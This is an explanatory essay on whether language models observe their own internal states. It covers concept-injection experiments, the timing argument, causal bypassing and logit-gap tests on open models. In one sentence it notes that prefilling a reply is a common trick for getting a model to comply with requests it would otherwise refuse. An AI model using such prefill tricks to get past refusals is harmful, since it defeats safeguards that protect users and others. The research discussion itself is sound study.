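# Timing as evidence that a language model observes its own states rather than reading its own output

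## What it means for a model to observe its state or to read its output

A large language model is a program that continues text, including text about itself. If someone asks a model how sure it is of an answer, or what it was about to write before an interruption, it gives a fluent reply. That reply may depend on the internal state it describes, or it may be a guess that anyone could make from the transcript.

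In *self-observation*, a model reports an internal state, and the report depends on that state through the model's internal processing rather than through text it has produced. In *self-interpretation*, a model infers its state from its behaviour, words or situation, as an outside observer would. Readers can seldom tell from a report's wording which of the two produced it.

The question became an experimental one in 2025, when Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic devised a way to inject "thoughts" into a model's network and ask the model about them (*New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reported that some replies announced the injection in their opening words, before the text contained any sign of it. This timing is the basis for arguing that the model could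 not have learned of the injection by reading its own output. Researchers have since spent a year testing this argument, and Shiller (2026), reviewing their results in *LLM Introspection*, called them "fairly messy". Following the dispute requires knowing where information sits inside a model and how it can move.

### How a transformer writes

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and each token has a position in the text. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, usually a high-scoring one, and appends it to the text, and the procedure repeats on the longer text. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the sequence at any moment as the given context followed by the tokens generated so far. The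 model therefore receives its own words as input, just as it receives the user's.

A stack of layers lies between the input and the scores. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, typically several thousand numbers long, which starts out as a numerical code for the token. Each layer takes in this vector and adds something to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, compares it to a long central wire that serves the layers as memory and communication channel. The numbers a model computes in this way are its activations, as opposed to the fixed weights it learned in training. In this debate, a model's "internal state" means some pattern in its activations.

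Each layer has two parts, an MLP and attention. The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. Roughly, the query describes what information to look for, the key describes what information the position has, and the value is the information that gets passed on. The model compares the query at position j with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at position j.

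Attention in these models does not use later tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model generates text from left to right, so when it writes a token, the later ones do not exist. During training, when the whole text is available, a causal mask imposes the same limit by setting the match with every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight.

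One rule about dependence follows, and much of the later argument rests on it. Write x(j, l) for the residual-stream vector at position j as it enters layer l. Then, in the form that DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give it (with slightly different symbols),

x(j, l+1) = F( x(1, l), x(2, l), …, x(j, l) )

where F stands for everything that layer l does. The activation at position j and layer l+1 depends on layer l at positions 1 to j, and on nothing else. No later position enters into it, and no higher layer.

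At the top of the stack, the model converts the last position's vector into logits. A logit is the raw score for one possible next token and can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A forward pass is one computation from the bottom of the stack to the logits.

Earlier positions never attend to later ones, so their keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them for each new token, and later positions access them through attention.

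### Two routes from a state to a report

An example conversation, stripped of its formatting, has six tokens: *Weather*, *?*, *Waves*, *Odd*, *?*, *Yes*. The user typed the first two, the model answered *Waves*, the user asked whether anything odd was going on, and the model answered *Yes*. If an experimenter had added a strong pattern for "the sea" to the residual stream at position 2, at the output of layer 20, how could that pattern have led to the *Yes*?

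The pattern could have influenced the answer through the text, a path we can call the text route. At position 2, the pattern travels up to the top layer and raises the logits of sea-related words, so the model writes *Waves* instead of *Sunny*. *Waves* then enters the bottom layer at position 3 as an ordinary input token. At position 5, the model attends to *Waves* and answers *Yes* because *Waves* is a strange answer to a question about the weather. Someone who had only the transcript could have made the same judgement on the same grounds.

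The information about the alteration could also have stayed inside the model. From layer 21 upwards, the model computed the keys and values at position 2 from the altered vector, and they are still in the cache. Attention in those layers can use them directly at position 5, so the model may answer *Yes* even if the word *Waves* played no part. Someone who has only the transcript can't access this internal route.

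Both routes end in the same vector at position 5 and the same word on the screen. Both also use the cache, so cache use doesn't distinguish them. *Waves* leaves keys and values there too, and in the higher layers these mix the token's identity with whatever attention fetched from position 2. Only the text route passes through the choice of a token. That choice reduces thousands of numbers to one word, and it is the only way for anything at the top of the stack to get back to the bottom.

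If the user instead asks *Odd?* straight away and *Yes* is the first token the model writes, the model can't have got its answer by reading *Waves* in its output, because it hasn't written that word yet.

The architecture contains an internal route, but that does not mean models use it, and DeLise and Cromelin keep the two claims separate. Their experiment tests whether models use it. They put a secret code into a prompt, followed it with filler, and kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache, so that the code's own keys and values were gone before the model had to answer. The model then chose among four candidate codes, so guessing would score 25%. With the code two positions past the edge, Muse Glimmer 30B picked correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97% and Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, while two small Qwen models managed 47% and 32%. The models could rely only on information that later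 positions had taken from the code while it was still in the cache. When DeLise and Cromelin made the models recompute the window from the raw tokens instead, average accuracy dropped to 24.4% as soon as the code had left the window. Recalling a code word is very different from describing an internal state, but cached activations can evidently carry usable information that the available text no longer contains, and some models use it far better than others.

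Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so the cache saves computation but adds no information. When they discarded the cache and recomputed everything in six models from four families, the models produced the same tokens. The tokens and weights determine the residual stream, so in a model that nobody has tampered with, the same text always produces the same state. A report that fits the state will therefore tend to fit the text too, and conversation alone can't show which of them it came from. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the state and keep the text the same.

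### The experimenter's tools

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept and pushes the model towards that concept when added to its activations. Researchers usually compute one by subtraction. To get a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. For single words, the method is to take the activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtract the average over many other words.

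*Concept injection* is adding a steering vector to the model's activations and asking the model about its own state. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where h is the original residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position, ‖h‖ its length, v the steering vector scaled to length one, and α the strength. The added piece is α times as long as what was there before, and for the three models in their study the best settings were 3, 5 and 6. This is no gentle nudge. A correct answer has two parts that can come apart: *detection*, which is saying that something was injected, and *identification*, which is naming what it was.

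A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's reply, as if the model had written it. Users of Anthropic's Claude models could do this, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and it is a common trick for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. For experimenters it has a different use, since it fixes the words in the reply whatever the model's state may be. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the phase in which a model processes its prompt, which has nothing to do with this.)

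The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's activations into token scores, a step normally applied only to the final layer, to show which token they favour. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for signs of detection in layers below the output, in a model that answered "no". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a newer technique from Anthropic that also reveals concepts a model is ready to put into words.

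*Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another, at a chosen layer and token position, to see what they cause. Suppose a model answers "yes" with an injection and "no" without. If copying one component's output from the injected run into the clean run changes the "no" to a "yes", that component helps cause the "yes". Unlike the logit lens, which only shows what is present at some point in the network, patching tests whether it affects the answer.

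### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

Accuracy is the plainest of them: the description must be true. Models often fail even this, for instance by claiming knowledge that they lack.

Grounding requires that a model's description of its state depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because it learned to in training, without inspecting its architecture. This description is accurate but not grounded. Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the description changes with it.

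Internality requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through its sampled output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) observes that hardly anyone would call it introspection if you learned you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. Your belief would be accurate, and it would also be grounded, since you would have seen a calm face if you were calm. But the causal path leaves your head and returns through your eyes, and a friend standing beside you could have used the same evidence. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post about experiments on open models, applies the comparison to language models. Lindsey gives two similar examples. In one, a model finds strange replies in its earlier turns and concludes that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its trained limits). In the other, an experimenter steers a model towards a single topic,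 and the model recognises the obsession after a few sentences of it.

Comșa and Shanahan, whose definition Lindsey discusses, do not include this requirement. They ask only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state, so a model that reads its own transcript can meet their definition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree with Lindsey on the requirement and add that the information must be unavailable to third parties without special access.

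Lindsey states the internality requirement in two slightly different ways. The first is that a state's influence on the model's description of it should not run through sampled outputs. The second is that a description does not demonstrate awareness if it *could* be inferred from prior outputs. Under the second, a model that used an internal route gets no credit if the text also gave the answer away. *Introspection in LLMs*, a LessWrong essay, objects to a strict version of the requirement that confines introspection to a single forward pass. Once tokens go back into the model, direct knowledge becomes hard to tell from inference, but the essay treats that as a limit on measurement, not on what introspection is. The objection seems right about the concept, but the strict version is still safer for an experimenter who needs a clean result. Zou and colleagues adopt it by scoring only the logits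 for the first token of the answer, before the model has written any answer it could read.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, rules out a case that meets the other three. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The question prompts the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and the influence stayed inside the network, but the model had not recognized anything before it produced the last word. Lindsey therefore requires that the report derive from an internal representation of the state as a state ("a thought about love", rather than a mere impulse towards the word), and that this representation exist before or during the report.

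Lindsey does not claim to have shown such representations directly, and the indirect evidence depends on which question the model is asked. If the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thought, an impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step has to connect the impulse to that answer.

### The timing argument

Of the four criteria, internality is the one that order in time can speak to. Lindsey argues that when a reply reports an injection at once, before the injection has affected the output in any way that would give it away, the mechanism behind the detection must be internal. Set out as premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

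1. To read a fact about its state off its own output, a model needs output, already written, that carries the information.
2. The report came before any such output.
3. So the model did not read the report off its output.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is almost trivially true. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about particular token positions, so researchers have to check it in each experiment. They need to determine which token first commits the model to the report, and whether any earlier token already depended on the injected state, even if it looks unrelated to that state to a human reader.

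The conclusion only rules out one source for the report, and three views differ on what the source is instead.

The view closest to Lindsey's is that a report counts as self-observation if it changes with the state and comes before any output it could be read from, because such a report must depend on the state by an internal route. A rival view is that the injection itself produces the report by pushing the model towards an affirmative answer, without the model recognising the state. A third view is that self-knowledge is self-interpretation, so even an early report is an inference from whatever evidence the situation already offers. This view has roots in the psychology of Bem and of Nisbett and Wilson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it among accounts that treat self-knowledge much like knowledge of other minds.

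## The view that the report comes before any output it could be read from

The main timing evidence for self-observation is Lindsey's injected-thoughts experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It covered nine Claude models then in service, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, none of which had encountered an injection in training. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* stressed this point because the models in earlier work had been fine-tuned for their tasks. Fine-tuning makes such a result harder to interpret, since it can teach a model to answer "yes" whenever something disturbs its activations.

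### The set-up

In the prompt, a user claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inner workings of models. The user says that certain patterns in the model's network correspond to concepts, and that the user can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind. Half the trials will contain an injection and half will be controls. The script supplies the model's reply, "Ok." The user then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

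Lindsey made the thoughts from 50 randomly chosen words, including *dust*, *trumpets*, *secrecy*, *milk* and *constellations*. To compute the vector for each word, Lindsey recorded activations at the colon just before the reply and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words.

Lindsey injected the vector at the line break before "Trial 1" and at every later token position, including those in the question and the reply. The opening message and the "Ok." come before the injection, and no position can draw on a later one, so their activations are the same with or without it. Lindsey tried four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spaced evenly from the bottom of the network to the top, always injecting a vector at the layer it came from, and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

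### What counts as a success

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, state that the tested model had noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. A reply failed if it opened with the word for the concept or gave that word before saying that the model had noticed something.

The rule about order enforces internality by excluding replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own earlier mention of the concept.

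The grader's instructions were slightly too lenient for this argument. They allowed the model to notice the concept "prior to, or along with" saying the word, and one of their examples of a good answer was "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. That sentence contains no separate announcement of a detection, so a model could produce it on impulse, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Any such answers counted as successes make the published rate somewhat too high as a measure of early detection.

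### How often it worked

Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and that Opus 4 did about as well. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Without an injection, the production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

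Twenty percent of 50 trials is only ten replies, and picking the best setting after seeing the results inflates the rate. The difference from the control trials is still too large to be luck. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and at that rate, ten or more false alarms would occur in about two of every million sets of 50 trials. Luck is even less likely because a success also had to name the right concept, whereas a reply naming any concept counted as a false alarm.

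Most trials failed. At low strengths the model usually denied that anything was there. At high strengths it stopped answering the question, as when an injection of *vegetables* produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me." At strengths in between, it gave replies such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept changed the model's words even though the model denied detecting it, which counts against the view that a strong enough injection amounts to a report.

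Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, gave many false alarms in Lindsey's tests, and none scored more hits than false alarms. Some variants trained against refusals also gave false alarms often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found detection without false alarms across varied prompts, and the detection was strongest when the model spoke as its trained assistant character. An early "yes" would mean little if the model didn't reliably say "no" on control trials, and that reliability seems to come largely from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

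Lindsey also injected vectors with no obvious meaning. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. It detected concept vectors more often when they were much shorter, so size alone doesn't explain detection. But at strength 4, it detected reversed concept vectors, which also have no obvious meaning, about as often as the originals. The words it reported for the reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but allows that the detection may have been genuine.

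### When the word comes first

When a concept was injected in later layers, the model often wrote the injected word before reporting an injected thought. With *amphitheaters* injected near the top of the model, Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought, then wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The scoring rule correctly counts this as a failure, because the word was already in the model's output when it changed its answer.

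The architecture suggests why this happens. A vector added at one layer can affect only the layers above it. If it is added two thirds of the way up, the model has a third of its layers left to detect that something is out of place and turn that into a "yes". If it is added near the top, the remaining layers may be enough to push a word into the output but too few to recognise the push. Once the model has written *amphitheaters*, however, all its layers can process the word. If that is right, the same model detected the injection internally when enough layers remained and otherwise relied on reading its own output.

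### One reply, token by token

One of the successful replies that Lindsey prints came from an injection of *constellations* at strength 2. The control reply to the same prompt began "I don't detect any injected thought". In both cases the model always took its most probable next token, so chance played no part in the difference between them. (Long words may take up several tokens, but treating each word as one does no harm here.)

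Before the reply begins, the only visible text is the prompt, which is identical in both runs. The model's only earlier turn is "Ok.", which the script supplied and which comes before the injection. A reader therefore could not use the text to tell which run this is.

The timing argument for detection rests on one token, the model's first, which is "Yes". When the model chose it, there was no earlier output that could have carried a trace of the injection, so the model could not have detected the injection by reading its own text.

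The model next writes "I detect an injected thought". The text already contains "Yes" in answer to a question about injected thoughts, so anyone reading it could continue it this way. These words make the reply sound more deliberate but add no evidence of detection.

The model continues, "It feels like a sudden awareness of", which still gives a reader no clue to the topic, and then writes "constellations". Even a reader with the list of 50 words would have had only a one in fifty chance of guessing it, so the name didn't come from the text either. But the name is weaker evidence than the "Yes", because the sentence needed a noun next and the injected vector was pushing the model towards this one at every position.

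The reply then mentions Orion and the Big Dipper, which anyone might mention after *constellations*. Its statement that there is "no contextual reason" for thoughts about star patterns is true, but a reader of the transcript could say the same. Nothing in the experiment can check the model's claim that the stars feel prominent in its "neural patterns". Lindsey accepts only the detection and the naming as verified, and warns that the model may have embellished the rest.

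Some successful replies don't open with "Yes". When *dust* was injected, the reply began "I notice something unusual", which first differs from the control reply at the second word. The same argument applies, because "I" alone gives no sign of the injection.

### Why the question matters

Lindsey also asked models "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" while adding the vector at every token position. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models.

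A correct answer that names the injected word can pass the timing test, because the text before the word may not reveal it. But an impulse to say the word is enough to produce that answer, so it is weaker evidence of recognition than a "yes" to the injected-thoughts question.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an argument that explains the difference in terms of *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention causes a true self-report without going through awareness of the state. The "love" example could be a case of this. Detection is harder to explain this way, because a vector for *constellations* has no direct connection with the idea of having received an injection, so something in the network has to link the two. This is the best reason for treating the early "yes" as self-observation, but it holds only if the injection doesn't make a "yes" more likely in some more mundane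 way.

The result was less clear when the prompt left out the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 20 percent of trials without an injection and in 42 percent with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. One, for *amphitheaters*, described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt strengthens an ability the model still has without it. The additional yes answers that didn't identify the concept could equally come from a general shift towards agreement.

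### The rival explanations Lindsey tested

An injection might turn any "no" into a "yes", perhaps by making the model less sure of itself. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 other questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about facts ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half about the model ("Do you get tired?"). At strength 2, which produced the main result, the model did not say yes more often. At much higher strengths its answers became incoherent but not affirmative. This rules out a bias toward yes strong enough to overturn any negative answer. The test is less informative about a modest bias, since a model can be very sure about penguins and much less sure about its own activations. *Introspection or entropy?* examines this objection using the scores behind the answers.

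A subtler alternative explanation is that the injection inclines the model to talk about the concept, and that the model may plan ahead and say "yes" to create an opening. In the original prompt, only a "yes" gives it an opening to bring up a concept such as constellations. Lindsey therefore changed the last line of the prompt to tell a model that detects nothing to talk about a concept of its choice, so that it could discuss constellations after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials, which is not meaningfully different from 20 percent at that sample size. This control is the more convincing of the two because it keeps the question about injected thoughts and removes only the supposed motive.

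The model might also be misreading its input. The vectors come from prompts that contain the word, so an injection might make the model process the conversation as though the word were in the text, and the model would then report a kind of hallucinated text. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated word such as *bread* over the tokens of a sentence like "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." The user asked the model either what word it thought about while reading the line or to repeat the line. At moderate strengths, and at the same layer that worked best for injected thoughts, Opus 4.1 could often name the injected word and copy the sentence correctly. Every model did better than chance. So the injection need not replace what the model reads, although the impulse explanation could again account for the model naming the word. The result was also sensitive to the prompt's wording,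 since removing "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

### How much Lindsey claims

Lindsey claims that models have "functional" introspective awareness, meaning that a model can sometimes describe its own state correctly because of that state, but calls the ability highly unreliable. Lindsey does not claim that models have human-like self-awareness or any kind of experience, or that the mechanism is known. One candidate is an anomaly detector, a part of the network that responds when activations differ from what is expected in the context. It would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what is normal depends on the prompt. It may respond only to anomalies in certain directions, because some concepts go undetected at strengths at which others are detected. Lindsey thinks the simplest account is a set of separate, narrow circuits. The prefill experiment fits that account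 because it worked best at an earlier layer.

The low success rate does not count heavily against so modest a claim. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying the experiments are "kind of on hard mode", since the model faces something it never encountered in training and must do all its introspection in a single forward pass. The timing argument requires this difficulty, because letting the model write before answering might well raise the score but would also let it base its answer on its own text.

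### Newer models

The 20 percent figure is for models from 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was describing newer ones, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, 2026). The closest thing to a repetition of Lindsey's experiments comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after those experiments. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the model's activations. Adding that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say that token now or later.

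Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, then prefilled its reply with a claim to have detected one, so the model only had to name the thought. With nothing injected, its most common answer was "elephant", which was also among the most common false alarms from one of Lindsey's models. The lens showed *elephant* already active while the model was reading the question, so even this apparent guess may have reflected something in its state. When the researchers injected a different word's direction into the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. When they injected *lightning*, the word did not appear earlier in the reply.

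This result is clearer evidence about naming than the 2025 one. The injection covered only the user's message, so the information had to reach the reply through attention to earlier positions, and no earlier output revealed it. The result does not test detection, because the prefill had already supplied the "yes".

Gurnee and colleagues also split concept vectors made by Lindsey's method into a part built from the lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, yet it produced correct names almost as often as the pure lens directions did. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength. Naming therefore depends on a small, specific part of the state, and a general disturbance is not enough. But the lens selects directions by their tendency to make the model say a word, so it is not very surprising that the model says that word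 when the response has a place for it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes further than this evidence allows in saying that Claude will tell you what these patterns contain if asked what it is thinking about.

Outsiders can't repeat the full experiment on the models most likely to pass it, because injection requires access to a model's activations. Shiller found that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection in models with public weights. Lindsey credits Shiller with inspiring one of the controls in the revised paper. Shiller concludes that researchers inside AI companies now have to show that their models are different.

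## The view that the injection itself produces the report

On the rival view, the injection causes a language model's early "yes" without anything in the network recognising it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that makes people agree with whatever they are asked, and then asks, "Has someone drugged you?" The patient says yes at once. The answer is true, the drug caused it, and it came before the patient had said anything revealing, yet the patient noticed nothing. Someone who holds this view can accept the timing argument in full, because the injection acts inside the network and can affect the answer without going through the text. The dispute is over whether anything in the network recognised the injection before the model answered.

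### Two effects of one cause

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, about a month after Anthropic published Lindsey's experiment. Researchers who intervene on a state hope that the altered state will then shape the model's report. But the intervention may also affect the report directly, in which case the report is true even if the model has no access to the state.

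Most interventions could produce a model's report directly, without the model observing the state it reports. Some researchers have fine-tuned a model to take risks and then asked it about its attitude to risk. The training may have made the model a risk-taker and separately taught it to call itself one. A hint in a prompt can likewise influence a model's reasoning and separately lead the model to mention the hint. Injecting a vector for "bread" may make a model say it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread.

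Morris and Plunkett nevertheless rated Lindsey's experiment above every other test they knew of, because the injected concept has no direct connection to the idea of receiving an injection. This reasoning applies only to detecting the injection, and they considered naming the concept much less informative because of cases like the bread example.

They admitted that such judgements rest on intuition about what an intervention could plausibly do, since nobody can guarantee that altering one part of a model's state changes nothing else. After a comment by Shiller, they added a note to the post conceding that even the detection question might not avoid the problem.

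Shiller's comment describes a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, the neuroscientist Penfield stimulates a subject's brain and asks whether the subject feels anything. The playwright has the subject say yes and describe an aardvark. The playwright sees no aardvark and doesn't care what the subject feels, but writes the "yes" so that the word can follow. If steering affects a model the way the bet affects the playwright, the model could say "yes" early because of what it is going to say later.

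Lindsey responded to this objection with a control that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Shiller accepted the control as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still wanted more experiments, because steering is imprecise and researchers don't understand it well.

### How a push towards "yes" can stay hidden

The aardvark explanation requires the model to plan ahead. An injection could bypass recognition more simply by raising the score for "yes" on every question. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often at the relevant injection strength. *Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 post by Agastya Sridharan, objects to counting answers because the count depends heavily on how sure the model already was.

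Sridharan measures the yes-no logit gap instead:

g = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the softmax function turns this gap into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Adding 3 to the gap always multiplies the odds of "yes" by e³, or about 20, but how much the probability changes depends on where it started. Suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance of answering "yes" to the question about penguins at the North Pole, which is a gap of about −9.2. Adding 3 raises the chance to about 0.2 percent, and a researcher who asked the question 100 times would still have about an 80 percent chance of never seeing a "yes". If the model starts at 50 percent, adding 3 raises the chance to about 95 percent.

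The same arithmetic applies to Lindsey's main result. Claude Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, but the true rate could still be 1 percent. A push of 3.2 logits would raise 1 percent to 20 percent, close to the published success rate, and would leave the penguin question at about a quarter of 1 percent. The results on the factual questions therefore don't rule out a general push large enough to matter. Lindsey's other control questions, such as "Do you get tired?", are a better check if the model is less sure of those answers, but how much better depends on the model's scores, which can't be determined from a count of answers.

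Shifts of this size do occur in an open model. *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, describes a prompt under which injection shifted the gap by 4.4 logits and raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 percent. The same shift would leave an answer that started at 0.01 percent below 1 percent. The post also reports only small shifts towards "yes" on control questions, but this is much less reassuring if the shifts are small only as probabilities and not in logits.

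### Tests on fourteen open models

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, had already compared a question about injected thoughts with a control question in Mistral 22B. The shift towards "yes" varied with the layer and strength of the injection in the same way for both questions. Godet found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models, including some with only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and attributed it to a confusion that affects every yes-or-no question.

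Sridharan's much broader study covered 14 models with public weights from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo). It used vectors for 50 nouns, seven evenly spaced depths up to the top of the network, and five injection strengths. The prompt kept Lindsey's introduction but told the model to answer only YES or NO. Sridharan measured the logit gap at the first token of the answer.

The basic comparison used the same injections on the detection question and on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?":

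score = (change in g on the detection question) − (change in g on the factual questions)

If a model recognises injections, its score should be well above zero, because an injected thought about oceans is relevant to the first question and irrelevant to the second. The mean score was +0.013 logits, with a 95 percent interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But individual models scored far from zero. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

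The average is weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests. Fourteen models that differ this much are too few to estimate the average for open models in general to within 0.15 of a logit. Those four scores alone would widen the interval to about one logit either way, so the published interval presumably treats many injections into the same model as separate observations. The average needs explaining less than the spread does, since an injection moves the detection question over 4 logits further than the factual ones in one model and almost 3 logits less far in another.

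Sridharan answers that the shift depends on the initial gap between "yes" and "no". Answers moved a long way towards "yes" when the model was very sure of "no", but only a little when it was less sure. Injection seems to pull confident answers towards uncertainty, an effect Sridharan calls compression. A model that is surer that it has no injected thought than that the Earth isn't flat would then get a positive score without detecting anything.

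To test this, Sridharan turned the questions round, so that "yes" became the correct answer when nothing was injected. The possible explanations then lead to different predictions:

| What the injection does | "Is the Earth round?" | "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes every answer towards "yes" | Moves towards "yes" | Moves towards "yes" |
| Pulls confident answers towards uncertainty | Moves towards "no" | Moves away from the answer the model favoured |
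| Triggers recognition | Hardly moves | Moves towards "no" |

The results were mixed. Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question, but it also became less sure of obvious facts, so the shift isn't clear evidence of recognition. Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B also lost a lot of confidence on the facts. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question. Qwen-14B became more inclined to call an injected trial a control trial, the opposite of what detection would produce. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the facts, so compression doesn't explain its factual answers.

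Sridharan doesn't know why the models differ, but suspects that the wording of the control-trial question confused some of them. The pattern became much clearer when Sridharan plotted each question by its starting gap. Large gaps shrank in both directions, as we would expect from compression but not from a simple push towards "yes".

In the remaining test, the prompt named a particular concept. For example, it said the researcher might have injected a thought about oceans and asked whether the model had detected one. Sridharan then injected either the vector for *oceans* or the vector for one of the five concepts least similar to it, such as *masquerades*. A model that could tell which thought it had received should lean towards "yes" much more when the concepts match. No model showed a statistically significant difference.

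That result also doesn't support the aardvark story in these models. A "yes" about oceans would be a much better way to introduce oceans than masquerades, so a model answering "yes" in order to bring up a concept should have treated the two differently. The test isn't decisive on this point, because a model that may answer only YES or NO can't go on to discuss either concept.

If the "yes" contains no information about the concept, the correct name in a longer reply must come from something else. Sridharan attributes it to *concept leakage*, in which the injected vector is still active when the model names the thought and pushes the model towards the right word. On this account, the model can say "yes" because of compression and then give the correct name because of leakage, without representing its state as a state.

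### Where the two-step account falls short

Compression alone can raise the probability of "yes" towards 50 percent by shrinking the gap between its score and that of "no", but it can't put "yes" ahead. A model that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would then sometimes say "yes", but one that always picks the most probable token would still say "no". Lindsey's *constellations* reply began with "Yes" even though the model was always picking the most probable token. If injection also changes the scores at random, "yes" might move ahead for some vectors, but that is an extra assumption, and Sridharan's averages don't show whether the random changes would be large enough.

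The averages may also hide a real effect. Lindsey found the best detection at one depth, about two thirds of the way up the network, whereas Sridharan's inversion averages cover all seven depths. One of those depths is the top of the network, where no later layers remain that could detect the injection.

Sridharan concludes that the open models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, internality and metacognitive representation. The claim about internality doesn't follow, because Sridharan measured the gap before the model had sampled any output. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the model's internal processing, even if the answer had nothing to do with the concept.

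The evidence bears more directly on metacognitive representation, but it doesn't settle that either. A model that could detect an anomaly without identifying it would also say "yes" to oceans and masquerades equally often, and there is separate evidence that models may detect anomalies this way. Sridharan's standard for genuine introspection is a circuit that reads a pattern at some middle layer, identifies it as anomalous and carries that result to the output by a path independent of the disturbance. Output scores can't show whether a network contains such a circuit.

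A member of Pearson-Vogel's team raised a different objection in the comments. Sridharan's code keeps the injection running at every position after the starting point, including while the model answers. The commenter argued that this adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept, which could cause the uncertainty Sridharan measured. Continuous injection also makes it impossible to separate leakage from identification. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject earlier in the conversation and stop before the model replies, so an active vector can't be supplying the name.

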